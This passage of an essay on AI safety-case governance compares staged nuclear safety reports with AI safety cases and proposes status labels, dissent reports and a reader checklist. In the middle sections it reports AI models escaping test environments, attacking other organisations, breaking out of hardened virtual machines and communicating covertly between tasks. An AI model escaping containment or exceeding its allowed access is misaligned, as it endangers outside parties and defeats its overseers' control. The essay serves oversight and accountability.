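Blank templates and openly partial sketches therefore resemble the Nimrod safety case least. Hypothetical examples are a little closer, because readers could mistake their invented results for real ones. A template that a developer had partly filled in with real test results would be much closer. Like the safety case BAE Systems handed over in 2004, it would mix genuine analysis with unfinished work, and a customer in a hurry might not notice which parts were unfinished.

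The Nimrod comparison fits best when a company uses a safety case or risk report about a real model to decide whether to go ahead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first Risk Report, notes that the report informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically force any decision. It also finds that some risks are missing and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered" to explain why. A missing risk in such a report could matter as much as the missing fire suppression did on the Nimrod. A safeguard that isn't running could matter as much too, as with Anthropic's unscreened contractor chats, although Anthropic disclosed that gap itself.

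## Ways to mark and check a document's status

Engineers in other industries avoid much of the confusion about unfinished safety cases by naming each document after the project's stage and agreeing in advance what the company may do once that document is good enough. AI researchers put words such as "sketch" and "template" in some titles, but no decision depends on those words.

### Staged safety reports

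In its June 2026 guide for inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, lists the usual names for a safety case at each stage of a plant's life. The table shows the stages up to operation and leaves out the later ones, which cover shutdown and dismantling.

| Stage | Typical name | What the company has to show | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety report | The main hazards, the design principles, and that somebody could in principle build and run the plant safely | Detailed design |
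| Before construction | Pre-construction safety case | The detailed design meets the safety objectives, with a list of work still to confirm | Building |
| Before operation | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety cases | The plant as built meets the safety criteria, and earlier assumptions still hold | Testing, then operation |
| Operation | Station safety case | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Continued operation, with regular reviews |

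The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects mostly "a statement of future intent, claims, and principles" at the design stage, and full arguments and evidence by the time a nuclear plant operates. The company should have an adequate safety case for each stage before it starts the next one. For instance, it has to show that the building layout allows safe operation before construction starts, because moving a reactor wall afterwards would be impractical. It can carry an unresolved issue forward only if it justifies doing so and has a plan to resolve the issue.

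The company that runs the site owns the safety case and is legally responsible for it. ONR can set "hold points", where work stops until the regulator is satisfied. ONR does not require particular names or a fixed number of stages.

Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in Somerset, shows how little an early safety report permits. ONR (2013) welcomed EDF Energy's publication of a pre-construction safety report for the site, and said the report would inform its decisions on the next stages, along with other documents that included a site-specific safety case. ONR had licensed the site the year before, so EDF's subsidiary had both a licence and a published safety report years before there was a reactor to operate, but it still needed permission to proceed.

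The regulators also assess reactor designs that nobody yet has a licence to build. One such design is the UK HPR1000. General Nuclear System's *Step 2* explains that the company agreed the scope of its preliminary report with the regulators beforehand, and that the report gave only a high-level overview. The company's next report, *Pre-Construction Safety Report V0*, had a chapter on "Generic Site Characteristics", so, like an AI template, it left a gap for whoever used the design at a real site. The company later published a V2. Readers can tell from these version numbers which report is newer, but not whether anybody has approved it.

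British defence projects go through similar stages. For army equipment, the duty holder and the project's safety official decide whether to sign each new issue of the document.

Stage names leave some ambiguity. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide to the licence condition on safety documents, treats the reports from all stages as parts of one safety case. A preliminary report is therefore part of a safety case, but someone repeating this could easily leave out "part of" and call the report a safety case.

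### What could carry over to frontier AI

A developer could also write a report for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, already sorts the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. The label "pre-release safety case" would be more specific than "safety case", and "pre-training safety report" would make clear that the finished model did not exist yet.

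The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for early reports. A reactor that hasn't been built contains no fuel, so its developer can promise in a preliminary report to provide evidence later without endangering anyone. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. The New York Times reported that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations (reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). An early report on an AI model therefore has to show that the current training and testing are safe, as well as how the company will make the final product safe.

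METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for a company's safety policy, has "Example Draft" in its heading, followed by a warning that many details are "illustrative or placeholders". The same warning would suit most safety case sketches.

ONR's guide ends with a block listing the job titles of its author and approver, the issue number, the publication date, the next review date and a summary of recent changes. An AI safety document could have a similar block on its first page. The table shows how this might look for the 2024 cyber template and for a finished safety case from an invented company, Northfield, about its invented model, Heron 2.1.

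| Field | Cyber template | Northfield's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Template; describes no real model | Safety case for public release |
| Model and use | None | Heron 2.1, as a chatbot on Northfield's website |
| Blanks and open items | All test results; answers to eight defeaters | Two minor items, each with an owner and a deadline |
| Expiry | When leading models can do apprentice-level cyber tasks | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model or its safeguards change |
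| Person who accepts the risk | Nobody | Ana Ruiz, chief executive |

Most of the facts about the cyber template are already in the paper or follow from it, but listing them together would let a busy official find them in ten seconds.

The version matters for policies and reports as well as models. While preparing *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, a guide to careful reading, Samadi (2026) had to correct a research dossier that misdated OpenAI's main safety policy by five months and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework when version 3.1 was current. A journalist on a deadline can also start from the wrong version.

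Open items need owners and deadlines because problems can otherwise stay on the list without being fixed. ONR's examples of poor practice include putting off shortfalls that the company could readily fix and addressing them only through an action plan "with uncertain timescales".

The expiry date would need the most adapting. ONR expects a full review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years, unless the company has a robust reason to wait longer. For a frontier model, a few months is more realistic. A date alone is not enough, because new tools can suddenly make a model more capable. Templates should have expiry conditions too. With one, later readers of the AI Security Institute's 2024 announcement would have known that "current systems" no longer meant the models they were using.

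Naming a person is stricter than ONR's practice, since its guide gives only job titles. But a name shows who is responsible more clearly than "the company" does, and anyone who doubts that Ana Ruiz accepted the risk can ask her.

ONR has also begun to expect safety cases to disclose where the authors used AI, for example to draft text or build arguments. AI developers could sensibly add this to the block, particularly when the case is about a model that helped write it.

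### OpenAI's review steps

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines deal with review more than labelling. As Bu describes them, the steps for a training run are:

1. Once the safety documentation is ready, someone else writes a "dissent report" (异议报告), which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
2. The training team has to respond to the report.
3. Senior leaders review the documentation. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
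4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the documentation, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the argument, such as a newly found security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

A senior leader is directly responsible for the documentation and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. Bu's Chinese leaves it unclear whether the dissenter comes from another team or the same one. A dissenter from another team would be much more independent.

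Requiring a response to written dissent may be the most useful step. The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives about weak security months before the models escaped. The executives told them testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI already had written dissent, but nobody was required to answer it. The company now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

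The vetoes are weaker than a regulator's hold point because everyone who holds one works for the company that wants to train the model. But the head of safety could still use a veto to stop a training run that worried no one else, which a majority vote would not allow.

Little is known about how OpenAI has used these steps, which it was still introducing when it published them. The first obvious opportunity to use them came three days later, on 1 October, when the company restarted training of its most advanced models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training had stopped for 11 days after experimental models used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. The pause therefore began about a week before the guidelines appeared, earlier than the Chinese news reports suggested.

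OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, explains the new precautions, which included moving training into offline environments and having the company's strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This is evidence about a real training setup, but it mainly concerns containment, and under the guidelines, a safety argument should also cover alignment and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published a dissent report, and no one is known to have used a veto.

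Around the time training restarted, OpenAI fired three safety employees. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its safety cases programme. The other two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were lead authors on the control sketch and the scheming paper. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that they acted within the company's norms and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urge OpenAI to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees.

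The letter gives only one side of a dispute. Still, a dissent report is of little use if its author fears being fired, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the author does. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### Lost labels and unread documents

A status label works only while it stays attached to the claim. The title is probably the best place for it, since people usually copy the title when they cite a document, but this isn't reliable. Clymer and colleagues' sentence about scheming cites the cyber template, which has "template" in its title, yet readers can't tell from the sentence that the source is a template.

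Authors can repeat the label next to anything people are likely to copy, so that copies are more likely to include it. If the scheming paper had called its 0.75% an "invented success rate" in the same sentence, anyone quoting that sentence would have had to alter it to hide that the figure was made up. Authors could also print "no real system" across diagrams.

Somebody also has to keep labels up to date. ONR's guide gives two different issue numbers for the document template its staff used, 5.8 on the cover and 6.1 at the end. That mistake is harmless, but a similar mistake in a model's version number might cause harm.

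A company could also use an honest label as an excuse not to finish its safety case, calling it "preliminary" for years while millions of people use the model. Nuclear companies can't easily do this, because they need an adequate case for each stage before moving on to the next. Without a similar rule, labeling a case "preliminary" doesn't make the company finish it.

Review has a similar weakness, since reviewers can sign without reading, as reviewers of the Nimrod safety case did. A developer could test for this by planting errors in the copy it gives reviewers and correcting them afterwards. If it plants five errors and a careful reader has a 60% chance of noticing each one, the chance that a careful reader misses all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A reviewer who reports none has therefore probably not read carefully. This tests only attention, so a reviewer could find every planted error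 and still miss a danger that nobody at the company had thought of.

### A check for readers

Samadi has a thorough method for checking a company's public safety claims. The reader scores the document from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, which are weighted to give a total out of 100. Evidence about the model's capabilities counts for 14 points, so a document with no such evidence could still get 86 if it were perfect otherwise. Samadi guards against this by having the reader rate confidence in the evidence separately.

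Five questions are enough to check a single sentence, such as "the lab has a safety case for this model", but a good answer to one does not make up for a missing answer to another.

1. **Which model?** The answer should be an exact version.
2. **Which use?** "Deployment" is too vague. Buhl and colleagues use it for anything from publishing a model's weights to applying the model to particular tasks. A footnote in their paper even has "internal deployment" where they apparently meant "external".
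3. **Whose evidence?** Somebody should have tested this version. Results from an older model may help, but invented results do not.
4. **Who reviewed it?** The reviewer should be independent and should have seen the parts that matter. METR, for example, reviewed two of the three areas of risk in Anthropic's August report.
5. **Who accepted it?** There should be a person and a date.

This invented sentence passes: "On 3 November, Northfield's chief executive, Ana Ruiz, accepted the safety case for using Heron 2.1 as a website chatbot, after the independent firm Calder reviewed the case and repeated Northfield's tests of that version."

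This one fails: "Northfield has a safety case for Heron, using a template from the UK's AI Security Institute."

| Question | Sentence that passes | Sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Heron 2.1 | "Heron", which could be any version |
| Which use? | A chatbot on Northfield's website | No answer |
| Whose evidence? | Northfield's, and Calder's repeat of the same tests | No answer; the template contains no results |
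| Who reviewed it? | Calder | No answer; the institute helped write the template but may never have seen Heron |
| Who accepted it? | Ana Ruiz, on 3 November | No answer |

The failing sentence sounds more official because it mentions a government institute, although the institute's involvement may have ended before Heron existed. A reader of the passing sentence knows whom to ask and that the safety case does not cover Heron 2.2 or a hospital's use of Heron to advise patients. The passing sentence does not prove that Heron is safe, because Calder's tests could have been poor, or Ruiz could have accepted a risk that most people would not.

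The failing sentence could still be true, because Northfield may have filled in the template and run every test, and the reporter may have left out the details to save space. The reader can ask Northfield for the filled-in version. If the company can send only the blank template, the reporter should have written that Northfield plans to write a safety case for Heron.
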